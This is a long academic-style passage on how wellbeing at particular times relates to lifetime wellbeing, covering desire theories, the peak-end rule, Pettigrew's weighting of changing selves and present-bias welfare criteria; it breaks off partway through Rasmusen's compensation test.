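Desire theorists also have to choose between adding up individual desires and judging a life as a whole. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, calls a desire theory *summative* if it gives each fulfilled desire a positive number and each frustrated one a negative number, in proportion to their strength, and adds up the numbers. A *global* theory counts only preferences about one's whole life, or about some part of it considered as a whole. On a global theory, the translator should compile her dictionary.

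Parfit argues for global theories with the case of a drug that makes an addict crave another injection every morning. The craving isn't unpleasant in itself, but it becomes very painful if she doesn't satisfy it within an hour. The injections and their after-effects are neither pleasant nor painful, and the rest of her day goes on as before.

Suppose the craving has a strength of 10, and that each day she also wishes, with a strength of 1, that she weren't addicted. On a summative theory, every day of addiction adds 9 to her life, or 3,285 a year, so making her an addict benefits her greatly. Parfit finds this incredible. Ignoring desires that a person would rather not have would also exclude the desire of someone in agony for it to stop, since she would rather not have that desire, and her agony is surely bad for her. Global theories exclude the cravings on the grounds that she already took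 them into account when she formed her preference not to be an addict.

In *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, Heathwood (2020) defends summative theories. He finds the idea of a global desire unclear, since the addict can also consider one part of her life, such as this morning's injection, as a whole. He also doubts that the case is possible, because it is hard to see how she could get no pleasure from an injection she badly wants, knows she is getting, and still wants while it happens. Parfit's own theory of pleasure, on which pleasant experiences are those we want while we have them, implies that she does get some. But then she resembles someone who looks forward to her morning coffee. She still wishes she weren't addicted, and Heathwood compares this to an aversion to innocent pleasures left over from a severe religious upbringing. He thinks it would be best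 to lose the aversion, but if she doesn't, she should enjoy the pleasure and put up with the weaker frustration.

Craving without pleasure doesn't seem impossible, since people pick at scabs and refresh their inboxes with some urgency and little enjoyment. Heathwood is more persuasive when he says that the word "addiction" suggests harms that Parfit has excluded. Either way, the case is consistent with the narrow constraint. Each morning the addict chooses to inject, and because withdrawal hurts, that morning goes no worse for her than it would have gone without the drug. The case instead casts doubt on the step from judging thousands of such mornings to judging her life as a whole.

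Parfit also compares fifty superb years with an indefinitely long life that is always barely worth living. If the long life is long enough, its small daily satisfactions add up to more than the good in the fifty years, but he would prefer the fifty years. Heathwood replies with a series of lives, each twice as long as the one before and about 95% as good per year. Each seems better than its predecessor. After ninety steps, a year is worth less than 1% of a year in the first life, and if "better than" is transitive, that last life is the best. Someone who prefers each life to the one before, but the first to the last, has circular preferences, so a global theory can't use all of them. It isn't obvious which preference to discard. The last life goes on for about 6 × 10^28 years, and people's intuitions about a life that long aren't very reliable.

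### Fleeting, lasting and fluctuating desires

A desire theorist can also discount passing desires without ignoring them. Mariqueo-Russell starts from *simple concurrentism*, the view that fulfilling a desire benefits someone in proportion to how strong the desire is when it is fulfilled. On this view, an enraged driver may gain more from shouting at another motorist than from finishing the book he has moderately wanted to write for years. If his enthusiasm dips just before the last page, finishing the book does him much less good than it would have a moment earlier.

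Mariqueo-Russell's *stability-adjusted* theory uses the average strength of a desire over its lifetime and magnifies it by how long the person has the desire. One way to write this is

benefit = average strength × g(duration),

where g rises more and more slowly, so that a weak desire doesn't become overwhelmingly important just by lasting. Suppose the urge to shout has a strength of 9 and lasts five minutes, while the desire to write the book averages 3 over four years. If g is six times as large for four years as for five minutes, the book is worth twice as much as the shout.

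One objection is that the theory implies people would gain by putting things off. Someone who wants to go for a run sometime today would benefit more from running in the evening than in the morning. Mariqueo-Russell accepts this for desires that leave the time open, and finds it plausible for a desire like climbing Everest, which can grow from a whim into part of someone's identity. Thirsty people wouldn't gain by waiting to drink, because they want water now and waiting frustrates that desire. The theory also gives equal value to fulfilling a desire that has tripled in strength and one that has shrunk to a third, if their average strengths and durations match. Mariqueo-Russell suggests that fulfilling the growing desire seems better only because it usually feels better, and most people also want to feel satisfied.

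Desires are also hard to count. Parfit's addict could have 14,600 brief cravings over forty years, or a single craving that lasts the whole time. If it is a single craving, adjusting for stability makes the problem worse. Mariqueo-Russell responds to the addict case differently. He distrusts intuitions about such extreme cases and points out that most people in the addict's position would want to be rid of the craving. Raibley (2013), in *Values, Agency, and Welfare*, discusses a theory that avoids the counting problem by tying wellbeing mainly to what people *value*, meaning what they stably care about and identify with. An urge to knock down icicles would then matter little, however often it returned.

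Both proposals require information that a single choice doesn't provide. A choice may indicate which of two desires was stronger at that moment, but calculating an average requires a history of choices. Even a complete history might not reveal which of her desires a person identifies with.

### Attitudes that count for the life but not for any moment

People also have desires about times other than the present. According to diagonalism, wellbeing at a time depends only on a person's attitudes at that time towards that time. Bykvist defends this view but doesn't calculate lifetime wellbeing by adding up the diagonal of the matrix, because people care about how their lives unfold. For example, they want to do the work before they get the gratitude, and would rather have a relationship that starts badly and ends well than the reverse. Bykvist uses five more cases to work out where such attitudes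 belong.

| Case | At T1, towards T1 | At T1, towards T2 | At T2, towards T1 | At T2, towards T2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6: hard childhood | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| 7: manuscript | 1 | 2 | none | none |
| 8: depressed artist | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | −2 | 2 | −4 | 4 |
| 10 | −2 | −4 | 2 | 4 |

In Case 6 a child hates her childhood and longs for a fulfilling adult life, which she later has. This doesn't make her childhood any better, but getting the life she always wanted should add some value to her life. In Case 7 a writer finishes her great work and immediately falls into a coma, during which the work comes out as she had hoped. In Case 8 an artist is too depressed to value her achievements and comes to appreciate them only when she is older. Bykvist thinks that in all three cases an attitude towards another time makes the life as a whole better without making either period better.

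Cases 9 and 10 raise a problem for crediting such attitudes to a particular time. Crediting them to the time at which the person holds them means adding up rows. In Case 9 both rows come to 0, although she disliked her life at T1 and likes it at T2, which is surely an improvement. Crediting them to the time they are about means adding up columns, and in Case 10 both columns come to 0, so the improvement is missed again. Moreno uses row totals to measure how well off a person is at a time, and column totals to measure how good a time is for that person. Moreno can therefore reply that one of the two totals reflects the improvement in each case, since the columns in Case 9 come to −6 and 6, as do the rows in Case 10.

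Bykvist holds that the combination of wanting a thing and getting it is what is good for someone. If she wants it at one time and gets it at another, the combination belongs to her life as a whole rather than to either time. Velleman similarly observes that when someone raised in hardship later sees her hopes come true, we don't say that her youth wasn't so bad after all.

Bykvist leaves open how much diachronic attitudes count compared with synchronic ones. He suggests that the answer may depend on how long the attitudes last, how they arose, how valuable their objects are, and how closely connected the person is psychologically to herself at the other time. To illustrate with a formula that is not Bykvist's, suppose lifetime wellbeing is the sum of the diagonal entries plus w times the sum of the others. The artist's life in Case 8 is then worth 2w, and the life in Case 9 is worth 2 − 2w.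 Case 9 is the better life if w is below one half and the worse one if w is above it, so knowing every number in both matrices isn't enough to rank them. Asking the person to choose between the lives wouldn't settle the ranking, because her choice would express another attitude that needed a weight.

### Is there any wellbeing at a time?

Bramble thinks there is no such thing as wellbeing at a time, so he rejects the starting point of the arguments so far. He argues that genuine wellbeing matters for its own sake, in that it can make the world better and give people reasons to act. A newly serviced car may be "doing well", but only metaphorically, because its condition doesn't matter in this way. Bramble then argues that only lifetime wellbeing matters for its own sake, and concludes that it is the only genuine kind.

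Bramble's argument rests mainly on the claim that only lifetime wellbeing matters for its own sake, which he supports in several ways. A parent looking into a crib wants the child to have the best possible life, and doesn't count a carefree childhood once as part of that life and again for its own sake. A life of eighty years contains about 2.5 billion seconds, and if each of them, and each longer stretch, mattered in addition to the whole life, people would have absurdly large amounts of wellbeing. He also imagines someone who could make her last years much more comfortable by taking a drug she has campaigned against, but whose life would be worse overall if she did. Bramble thinks it would be in her interest to refuse, however great the comfort.

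The crib and the seconds are problems only for someone who adds the value of the moments to the value of the life. An additivist counts each moment once and regards the life as their total, so she could equally well conclude that the moments are what matter. The campaigner is a better example, but it assumes that a great deal of comfort could leave her life worse overall, which an additivist would deny. Velleman agrees with Bramble that a life is more than a sum, but still thinks that what is good for someone at a moment really is good for her then. (He even thinks that a cow has *only* momentary wellbeing, because it can't care about its life as a whole.)

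If Bramble is right, the narrow constraint, W(a, t) ≥ W(b, t), compares quantities that do not exist. An observer could still conclude that a thirsty person enjoyed her drink, but that would be a fact about her experience, not yet about her wellbeing. The natural repair is to let W(a, t) stand for what the time t contributes to her life, but that contribution depends on the rest of her life. Bramble describes someone who giggles at a sitcom she knows by heart, and supposes that watching it yet again adds nothing to her life. She may well prefer it to staring at the wall. On the repaired version, whether it is any better for her depends on all her other evenings, so the constraint is no longer narrow and has become a claim about her whole life.

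### How people sum up their own experience

Psychologists have tested whether people add up moments when they judge their own past experiences. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, distinguish *instant utility*, which is how good or bad a moment feels at the time, from *remembered utility*, which is how a person later rates the whole episode. They also define *total utility*, which is how good the episode was according to three rules:

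1. Adding a neutral stretch, neither pleasant nor unpleasant, doesn't change the total.
2. Making a moment feel better never lowers the total.
3. Replacing one part of an episode with a part that has a higher total raises the total of the whole.

They prove that these rules hold exactly when total utility ranks episodes by

U = ∫ v(u(t)) dt,

where u(t) is instant utility and v is a function that never falls as u rises and is 0 at the neutral point. Order therefore makes no difference. The third rule does most of the work, and it is the one Velleman would reject, because it implies that a part's contribution doesn't depend on what comes before or after it. Kahneman and colleagues think it is reasonable only if u(t) already includes every such influence. They also apply the theory only where a separate value judgement makes pleasure and pain the right standard, so they are not offering a complete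 theory of a good life.

People's own ratings follow a different pattern. In one study, participants watched sixteen short films, half of them pleasant and half unpleasant, and moved a knob to record how they felt. Each film had a version of about 45 seconds and one of about two minutes. The average of the knob ratings at the most intense moment and in the final moments correlated with participants' later ratings at 0.77 for pleasant films and 0.69 for unpleasant ones. With that average held constant, the later ratings' correlations with duration were 0.06 for pleasant films and −0.02 for unpleasant ones. Psychologists call the first pattern the *peak-end rule* and the second *duration neglect*.

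Patients undergoing a colonoscopy in Toronto reported their discomfort every 60 seconds and later rated the "total amount of pain experienced". The procedures lasted 23 minutes on average (standard deviation 13 minutes). Again, the peak-end average correlated well with the ratings (0.67), while duration barely correlated with them (0.03). In a randomised trial with 682 patients, doctors left the instrument in place for about an extra minute for half of them. The extra minute was mildly uncomfortable, but for many patients it was less painful than what came before. The patients who had the longer procedure rated it as less bad overall.

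The cold-water experiment tested whether such memories affect choices. In the short trial, participants held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which still hurt. They later chose which trial to repeat. Of 32 participants, 69% chose the long one. For 21 participants, pain clearly fell during the extra 30 seconds, from an average of 8.5 to 4.4 on a 14-point scale. Of these, 17 chose the long trial, compared with 5 of the other 11. In a repeat of the experiment with 37 new people, 65% chose the long trial. The researchers found a similar preference with unpleasant noises.

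*All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, a meta-analysis by Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), found the peak-end effect to be large and robust, and stronger than the effect of duration. It is less clear how far the effect extends to whole lives. Kahneman and colleagues warn that the episodes they studied were short, that the participants were passive, and that no episode mixed pleasure with pain. A pain scale may also miss fear or relief. Memories are also part of later experience. If a patient remembers her colonoscopy as less awful, she may dread the next one less, and even on the additive view, years of slightly less dread could outweigh a minute of discomfort.

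The cold-water choices do look like mistakes. Most participants knew which trial was longer, and people who compare descriptions of such trials side by side almost always pick the shorter one. The colonoscopy patients who rated their total pain also gave poor answers if they ignored duration, because a total depends on it.

Peak-end judgement might explain the appeal of Velleman's improving life. With the numbers in the table, its peak and end average 4, while those of the declining life average 0.5, though the experiments didn't test the rule on lives that contain both good and bad periods. But many people still prefer the improving life when they can see both lives at once and know that the totals are equal. The two marriages have the same peak and the same end, so the rule can't explain a preference between them. Someone who prefers the marriage that matured is probably judging how the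 bad years are related to the good ones, which no record of moments includes, rather than adding up her days badly.

The cold-water participants all pulled their hands out as soon as the experimenter allowed it. This was also a choice, made while their hands were still in the water, and it fitted their moment-by-moment reports of pain. Minutes later, most of them went against those reports when they chose from memory which trial to repeat.

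## Preferences that change over a life

The cold-water participants changed their minds because they misremembered the trials, but other changes involve no mistake. A new parent comes to care more about an evening with the baby than an evening with friends, and someone who loved danger at twenty prefers gardening at seventy. Such changes are lasting and often foreseeable, and some result from people's own choices.

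### The marriage case

Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, considers someone who is thinking of getting married and knows that he will prefer to be single if he marries and to be married if he stays single. His preferences don't provide a fixed ranking of the two lives, because he will prefer whichever one he doesn't lead. The philosopher choosing between Oxford and fiddling had the opposite problem, since he would come to prefer whichever he chose. The man considering marriage can't wait for his preferences to settle either, since waiting means staying single.

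It helps to know how strong the preferences are. Suppose they are as follows, with invented numbers:

| | Attitude to married life | Attitude to single life |
|---|---|---|
| If he marries | 3 | 5 |
| If he stays single | 4 | 1 |

Bykvist again solves this by counting only how a person feels about a life while he is leading it. So the man should compare the 3 he would give married life as a husband with the 1 he would give bachelor life as a bachelor, and get married, even though he will then wish he were single. The 5 doesn't count because it is the rating he would give bachelor life as a husband.

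This is plausible, because he has to live the life he picks. But the solution requires knowing how strong his attitudes would be in each life, and it favours changes that make people easy to please. If joining a sect would lead him to rate his life at 9, he should apparently join, whatever he thinks of sects now. Bykvist could exclude attitudes that aren't autonomous, but parenthood and professional training also change people's values in ways they don't control, so it is hard to say where the exclusion would stop.

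### Which times count

The man also has preferences now, before he decides, and on one view only those matter. The best argument for this view is that someone who values a thing isn't willing to drop it just because other values would be easier to satisfy. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, takes this argument seriously but gives a case in which present preferences are a poor guide. Erik's pension scheme offers him a free trip to a white-knuckle theme park when he is ninety if he pays in an extra £50 this month. He would love the trip now, but he probably won't at ninety. One could reply that Erik now wants to enjoy himself at ninety, so his present preferences already count against the offer.

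Not everyone's present preferences include such concern for the future. In *The (Im)possibility of Prudence*, Moreno imagines a person who now prefers that all her later years go badly. Even if that preference is not irrational, her life will clearly go worse if she acts on it. So although present preferences might determine what it is rational for her to do, they don't determine what is good for her.

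Another view applies diagonalism to decisions, judging each time by the preferences the person has then. If someone likes lemon sorbet on Mondays and dark chocolate ice cream on Fridays, and is asked on Monday what he would like delivered on Friday, he should ask for chocolate. This view also gives the right answer about the theme park. Pettigrew objects with the case of Chinara, who is thinking of writing a novel. The whole time she is writing, she will badly want to have written one, though she won't much like the writing itself. She knows that novelists tend to lose this desire once the book is finished. She would never get something while she wants it, but it seems perfectly reasonable for her to write the book. Pettigrew also objects that the view recommends any change of values, however drastic, if the person's life would satisfy her new values better than it would have satisfied her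 old ones.

The third main view, *temporal neutrality*, gives all times equal weight. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates argues that an immediate pleasure differs from a later one only in amount. Pettigrew compares caring about the date to preferring a £10 note because it is in someone's right hand rather than their left. This is a good argument for neutrality about when good things happen, but it is less clear that people should be neutral about when they hold a preference. A woman might not mind whether a treat comes on Monday or Friday and still see no reason to give weight to the wishes she had at age six.

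Pettigrew's main objection to equal weights is that they alienate people from their own decisions. A person may share few memories, beliefs or values with herself in fifty years' time, yet equal weights would count that distant self's preferences as much as her present ones. But this is an objection to equal weights as a rule for making decisions, and a biographer who gives equal weight to every period of someone's life when judging how well it went doesn't alienate that person from her decisions. Equal weights therefore seem more defensible as a measure of wellbeing than as a way to choose.

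### Preferences a person no longer has

When Parfit was young, he wanted above all to be a poet, and this desire did not depend on his continuing to have it. He later lost the desire, which raises the question of whether it still gave him a reason to write poems. The philosopher Richard Hare described a similar case, in which a boy wants to be an engine driver but has become a classical scholar by eighteen, when he is unexpectedly offered the job. Richard Brandt thought it would be strange to base a decision partly on what one wanted ten years ago, and most people would probably agree in the engine driver case.

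The best argument for counting past preferences is that a preference a person doesn't have yet can apparently count, so it seems arbitrary to ignore one she used to have. Dale Dorsey likewise argues that people can benefit their past selves and that standard accounts of prudence have difficulty accommodating this.

Defenders of past preferences sometimes cite a lifelong atheist who panics on his deathbed and wants a priest. Pettigrew thinks this case proves little, because the man probably still has his old values and is merely tempted to act against them. If he had really converted, as a visitor to the Vatican might after days in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà*, few people would object to his calling a priest.

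Pettigrew prefers the case of Blandine, who spent years wanting to be a musician. She practised and studied when she could have been out with friends, partly so that she would have other skills to earn a living with. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music, and now she must choose between joining a band and taking up a place to study physics, which she earned through her studying. Pettigrew compares her to Roshni, whose late grandmother gave up her own interests to educate Roshni and hoped she would go to university. It seems reasonable for Roshni to give her grandmother's hopes some weight, and so for Blandine to give some weight to what her past selves wanted. Pettigrew even argues that people who have justly benefited from certain sacrifices by their past selves are *obliged* to give those selves' preferences some weight.

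The comparison with Roshni gives Blandine a reason to consider the band, but it doesn't show that her life would go better if she joined it. Roshni may owe her grandmother something, but meeting an obligation doesn't necessarily make a person better off.

### Pettigrew's weighted average

Pettigrew treats a person's selves at different times as a group that has to reach a joint decision. He distinguishes *local utilities*, which measure how much a person values outcomes at a given time, from *global utilities*, which she should use to make decisions. Her global utility for an outcome is a weighted average of her local utilities. If she takes option a and events follow course s, it is

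U(a, s) = α₁U₁(a, s) + α₂U₂(a, s) + … + αₙUₙ(a, s),

where Uᵢ is her local utility at time i and the weights α are not negative and sum to 1. A course of events includes how her values develop, and only the selves who exist in that course of events have a say about it. She then picks the option with the highest expected value,

V(a) = Σ P(s | a) × U(a, s),

where P is how likely she now thinks each course of events is if she takes that option. Pettigrew doesn't average her beliefs over time, because sensible present beliefs already take past evidence into account. Her present values don't take her other values into account in the same way.

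In his main example, Aneri has to choose between training as a police officer and working as a conservation officer. She currently rates police work at 3 and conservation at 5, because police work would leave her little room to direct herself. But she expects that police training would make her value conformity more, and that she would then rate police work at 10. If she chose conservation, her values would stay the same. If her present self has weight α, her future self has weight 1 − α and her past selves have none, then

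police: 3α + 10(1 − α) = 10 − 7α

conservation: 5α + 5(1 − α) = 5.

The verdict flips at α = 5/7, or about 0.71.

| Weight on present self | Police | Conservation | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | police |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 5 | police |
| 5/7 | 5 | 5 | neither |
| 0.9 | 3.7 | 5 | conservation |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | conservation |

The two extremes correspond to views already discussed. With a weight of 1, only Aneri's present preferences count, and with a weight of 0, the formula compares how she would feel about each career while pursuing it, as Bykvist's solution does.

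Pettigrew averages utilities instead of preference orderings because orderings omit how strong the preferences are. Suppose that three voters rate options a and b at 10 and 1, 4 and 5, and 7 and 3. Option a wins with an average of 7 against 3. If they instead rate the options at 5 and 4, 1 and 10, and 6 and 4, option b wins with an average of 6 against 4. In both cases two voters prefer a and one prefers b, so a method that uses only their orderings must give the same result both times. Pettigrew argues for weighted averages in particular because, for any other compromise, some alternative is closer to *every* voter's ratings.

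Another drawback of averaging utilities is that the verdict can depend on how finely one describes the outcomes. Pettigrew imagines deciding whether to adopt a child called Sophie. If the outcome is just "becoming Sophie's parent", all his selves rate it at 2 and not adopting at 1. But Sophie might turn out to be an introvert or an extrovert, and his later selves would come to value whichever they thought more likely, though they would sometimes guess wrong. If these possibilities are described separately and his selves at three times get equal weight, adopting scores 0 and not adopting still scores 1. Pettigrew's remedy is to describe outcomes in so much detail that no further detail would change any self's rating. This makes the verdict stable, but few people could list everything they will ever care about.

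### Comparing one self's utilities with another's

Aneri's decision depends heavily on the number 10. Pettigrew describes police work as suiting her later values only very slightly better than conservation suits her present ones. If we replace the 10 with 5.5 to fit that description, she should join the police only if her present self has a weight below 1/5.

We couldn't work out from Aneri's later choices which number is right. We can measure a person's utilities at a single time by finding out which gambles she would accept, but this doesn't fix the zero or the unit of the scale, which also differ between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Suppose that as a police officer Aneri would rate police work at 10 and conservation at 1. If we subtract 4.5 from both, the ratings become 5.5 and −3.5, and she would still rank every option and gamble in the same way. The subtraction matters for her decision because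 the later self who would give these ratings exists only if she joins the police.

Pettigrew considers several ways to put different selves' utilities on one scale. One could give everyone's worst outcome a 0 and best outcome a 1. But then a man who imagined a worse form of torture would raise his utility for lemon ice cream, which is absurd. John Harsanyi suggested relying on empathy, so Aneri would ask whether she would rather be her present self in one situation or her later self in another. This may work for small changes, but the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people can't imagine having some new outlooks, such as a parent's.

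If Aneri's new career doesn't affect some preference, such as how much she prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla, the strength of that preference fixes the unit of the scale but not the zero. Even her rating of a complete outcome in which she eats chocolate ice cream will change, since the outcome also includes her career.

Pettigrew himself proposes comparing changes in a person's values over time with differences between her values at one time. Aneri currently rates conservation 2 points above police work. Suppose she could judge that police training would raise her rating for police work by three and a half times that gap and lower her rating for conservation by twice the gap. Her later ratings would then be 10 for police work and 1 for conservation. (Pettigrew asks for pairs of equal differences, but multiples work in the same way.) This is probably the best of the proposals, but it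 still requires her to predict how much her feelings will change.

### Choosing the weights

Pettigrew thinks rationality puts almost no constraints on the weights, but he suggests considerations that people might reasonably use to set them. Most of these rely on Parfit's idea of psychological connectedness. A person might give more weight to selves who share more of her memories, beliefs and values. Since these connections usually weaken with time, distant future selves tend to get less weight than near ones. Past selves can also earn weight by making sacrifices, as Blandine's did.

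Susanne Burri objects in her *Review of Richard Pettigrew’s Choosing for Changing Selves* (2022) that Pettigrew's formula gives people little practical guidance. Suppose Fernando can make a binding commitment to give 10% of his pension to charity. He wants to, but he knows that once he retires he will want to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Connectedness favours his present values, so he should commit. But suppose Fernanda wants the portraits now and will want to give to charity later. By the same reasoning she should commit to the portraits, although one could reasonably give more weight to her later, morally better values. The formula allows either choice. Burri still recommends the book, because she doubts that any work in decision theory could do much better.

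Weights based on connectedness also shift as a person changes. Early in her police training, Aneri might pay for a post with some autonomy, and later pay again to swap it for one without, although she could have had the second post for free. Pettigrew doesn't consider such patterns irrational, though economists often do. The shifting weights are a bigger problem for judging how well Aneri's life went as a whole, because the answer would be different in each decade even though the life is the same.

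### An impossibility result for single lives

Suppose we could solve all these problems and knew how well a person would fare at every time in every life open to her. Moreno proves that we still couldn't rank the lives in a way that satisfies six plausible conditions. She adapts a theorem that Gustaf Arrhenius proved in population ethics, which compares populations that differ in size and in how well off their members are. In Moreno's version, periods of one life take the place of people, and lives can differ in length. The conditions are:

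- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Egalitarian Dominance*: if two lives are equally long and wellbeing is constant in each, the one with the higher level is better.
- *Dominance Addition*: improving every period of a life and adding more periods with positive wellbeing doesn't make the life worse.
- *General Non-Elitism*: lowering a good period by one unit doesn't make a life worse if enough lower periods rise to the same new level.
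- *General Non-Extreme Priority*: lowering any one period by one unit doesn't make a life worse if enough periods rise from barely good to superb.
- *Non-Repugnance*: a superb life isn't always worse than one that contains terrible suffering followed by enough time that is barely worth living.

The proof goes through a series of five lives, shown here with illustrative numbers.

| Life | 50 years | 10 years | A long stretch | A much longer stretch |
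|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | – | – | – |
| 2 | 101 | – | – | – |
| 3 | 102 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 102 | −1,000 | 102 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | −1,000 | 3 | 3 |

Life 2 is better than life 1 by Egalitarian Dominance, and life 3 is at least as good as life 2 by Dominance Addition. To reach life 4, we lower the ten years one unit at a time and make up for each loss by raising enough other periods to 102, as General Non-Extreme Priority allows. To reach life 5, we lower the superb periods step by step while raising others, as General Non-Elitism allows. By Transitivity, life 5 is better than life 1. We can do this for any length of superb life and any amount of suffering, which contradicts Non-Repugnance.

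So at least one condition must be rejected. Moreno doesn't think it should be either of the dominance conditions. Averaging wellbeing over time violates Dominance Addition, for example. One period at 100 followed by nineteen at 5 averages 9.75, so on this view it would be worse than a single period at 90.

Adding up wellbeing satisfies every condition except Non-Repugnance. One possible defence is that the person who suffers in life 5 also gets the extra years, whereas in a population the benefits go to someone else. Moreno replies that we may be overrating life 5 because we value long lives. If each period in both lives lasted a million years, it would seem cruel to choose the torture and the barely tolerable ages for someone else.

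Giving up Transitivity allows a view that Moreno develops from Donald Bruckner's work. For each period of a life, we take the loss compared with the same period in the other life and add a discounted share of the losses at other times. The better life is the one whose largest total is smallest. This blocks the proof because small losses at each step can add up to a large loss between the first life and the last. But someone with intransitive preferences may pay for a series of trades that repeatedly brings them back to where they started. The view can also favour a short life over an endless happy one. If losses count half as much for each period further away, a life with a single period at 452 beats one that starts at 1 and then stays at 150 forever.

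Other views put thresholds into wellbeing itself. Jacob Nebel has proposed a theory for populations on which a large enough advantage in *important* wellbeing outweighs any amount of *trivial* wellbeing. Applied to a single life, this theory violates General Non-Elitism, and it too can favour a short superb life over an endless, fairly happy one. Moreno suggests a threshold only for unbearable suffering, which avoids that result but violates General Non-Extreme Priority. For example, if −50 is unbearable and −49 isn't, a life with one period at −50 and any number at 1,000 may fail to be better than a life with one period at −49 and the rest at 1. Both views also leave some lives incomparable.

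Moreno doesn't choose between these options. For lives of ordinary length, adding up wellbeing seems less repugnant than the proof suggests. With the numbers in the table, life 5 has a higher total than life 1 only if it contains more than 5,000 years at 3. The theorem is still a problem for anyone who wants a rule that covers every possible life.

### Would better-informed preferences help?

Perhaps preferences conflict over time only because people are ignorant or confused. Harsanyi held that the preferences that matter are those a person would have if she "had all the relevant factual information" and were in the best state of mind for rational choice. This would help with some versions of the marriage case. If the husband envies single people because he has forgotten how lonely he was, accurate information might remove the conflict.

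Bykvist replies that informed preferences can change too. A husband and a bachelor could know all the same facts about both lives and still care about different things. Likewise, Aneri could know exactly what police work involves both before and after her training, yet rate it 3 before and 10 after. More information would settle her case only if her ratings were estimates of some objective value and one was more accurate than the other.

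Another way to idealise is to ask what a person *wants* to want. In Pettigrew's example, Giang values seriousness and not frivolity, but wishes he valued frivolity a little more. That wish may give him a reason to spend time with a more light-hearted friend. But such wishes can change along with the preferences they are about. Someone who is happy without children, and glad to feel that way, may later be happy as a parent and glad of that instead.

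Fumagalli's defence of informed-preference theories is less demanding than Harsanyi's proposal. He distinguishes *informed* preferences, which people can form with accurate information and careful judgement, from *ideal* ones, which would require complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. Critics object that a fully informed version of a person might be so different from her that its preferences would have little to do with her good. Fumagalli thinks that objections like this count against ideal preferences but not informed ones. He also allows that satisfying incompletely informed and partly inconsistent preferences can constitute welfare, and that how much information a person needs can vary with the choice she faces.

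This makes informed preferences more realistic, but it doesn't show how to combine the preferences a person has at different times. Consistency conditions such as transitivity apply to one set of preferences at a time, so Aneri could satisfy them before her training and again after it. Even if both sets of preferences were well informed, she would still need to decide whether to give her present self more or less than 5/7 of the weight.

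## Predictable conflicts between plans and choices

Police training would change Aneri's values, whereas the woman who stays up for another episode keeps the same values all day. Both at breakfast and at eleven at night, she would agree that the episode is worth 6 and the tiredness −8. But every day she plans to go to bed on time, and most nights she doesn't.

### Present bias in numbers

In a 1999 example from the economists O'Donoghue and Rabin, people choose between doing seven hours of an unpleasant task on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. On 1 February, nearly everyone would choose the seven hours. When 1 April comes, most people would put the work off, even though they would then have to work an extra hour.

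Economists usually describe this pattern with *quasi-hyperbolic discounting*. Let u(t) be how well period t goes. At time t, a person chooses as if she were maximising

U(t) = u(t) + β[δu(t+1) + δ²u(t+2) + δ³u(t+3) + …].

The factor δ represents ordinary impatience and shrinks the value of an outcome a little more with each period of delay. The factor β represents present bias and applies once to anything that isn't happening now, however long the delay. A β of 1 means no present bias. Phelps and Pollak used this formula in 1968 to discount the wellbeing of later generations, and David Laibson applied it to a single person in 1997 (Rasmusen 2012, *Internalities and Paternalism*). O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, grant that the model isn't literally correct, but they think it has improved economic analysis in many areas.

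Suppose that the woman has a β of 0.5 and that δ is 1, so she doesn't discount in any other way. At night, another episode is worth

6 − 0.5 × 8 = 2,

so she watches. A day ahead, both the pleasure and the tiredness are in the future, and the episode is worth

0.5 × (6 − 8) = −1,

so she would rule it out if she could. Without any discounting, it is worth 6 − 8 = −2.

Ordinary impatience can't produce this reversal. If β were 1 and δ were 0.5 per period, the episode would still be worth 2 at night and 0.5 × 2 = 1 a period earlier. Both values are positive, so she would plan to stay up late and then do so.

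The narrow constraint doesn't help here, since everyone can agree that the hour is better with the episode. People disagree about how heavily the next day should weigh against that hour.

### Whose evening is it?

The simplest answer is the *long-run criterion*, which O'Donoghue and Rabin helped popularize. It keeps δ but sets β to 1, on the grounds that present bias explains what people do but shouldn't affect what counts as good for them. The episode is then worth −2, so the woman should go to bed.

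Economists still use people's long-run preferences as the criterion for welfare. Gottlieb and Zhang (2021) study long-term contracts in which present-biased consumers repeatedly consume more now and postpone the resulting cut to the next period. Their consumption stays smooth until the last period, when it falls. Under the long-run criterion, the welfare loss from present bias vanishes as the contract gets longer, because the last period has less relative weight. This result depends on the criterion, since the person living through the last period still bears the cut.

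A second approach is to maximise the utility of the first self, as if she could bind all the later ones. Rasmusen calls this the *precommitment criterion*. If the first self is the woman the day before, the episode is worth −1 to her, so she should go to bed. This agrees with the long-run criterion because β shrinks the pleasure and the tiredness equally. But if the first self is the woman at eleven at night, she values the episode at 2. Her favourite plan is to watch tonight and go to bed on time every night after that. Tomorrow night she will want to make the same exception. Economists often avoid this problem by starting their models before anything pleasant or unpleasant can happen.

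The *multi-self Pareto criterion* gives every self a say. A change is an improvement only if it makes her better off at one time or more and worse off at none. The value of watching, compared with sleeping, depends on when she judges it:

| Time of judgement | Value of watching |
|---|---|
| The day before | −1 |
| At night | 2 |
| The next day | −8 |

Neither option is better for all three selves, so the criterion doesn't rank them. The −8 assumes that by the next day she no longer cares about last night's pleasure. Economists often assume this, but Bernheim and Rangel (2008) object in *Beyond Revealed Preference* that no choice could confirm it, because nobody can choose what happened yesterday. The assumption doesn't affect the result here, because watching would still be worth −2 to her the next day if she gave last night's pleasure its full weight.

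Rasmusen's own proposal is a compensation test. Economists often support a policy if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, whether or not they actually do so, and he applies this idea to the selves of one person. Suppose that a unit of money always buys a unit of wellbeing, and that the woman could somehow pay herself an amount P out of tomorrow's money to go to bed tonight. Her gains from the deal would be:

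- the day before: 0.5(P − 6) + 0.5(8 − P) = 1
- at night: P − 6 + 0.5(8 − P) = 0.5P − 2
- the next day: 8 − P.

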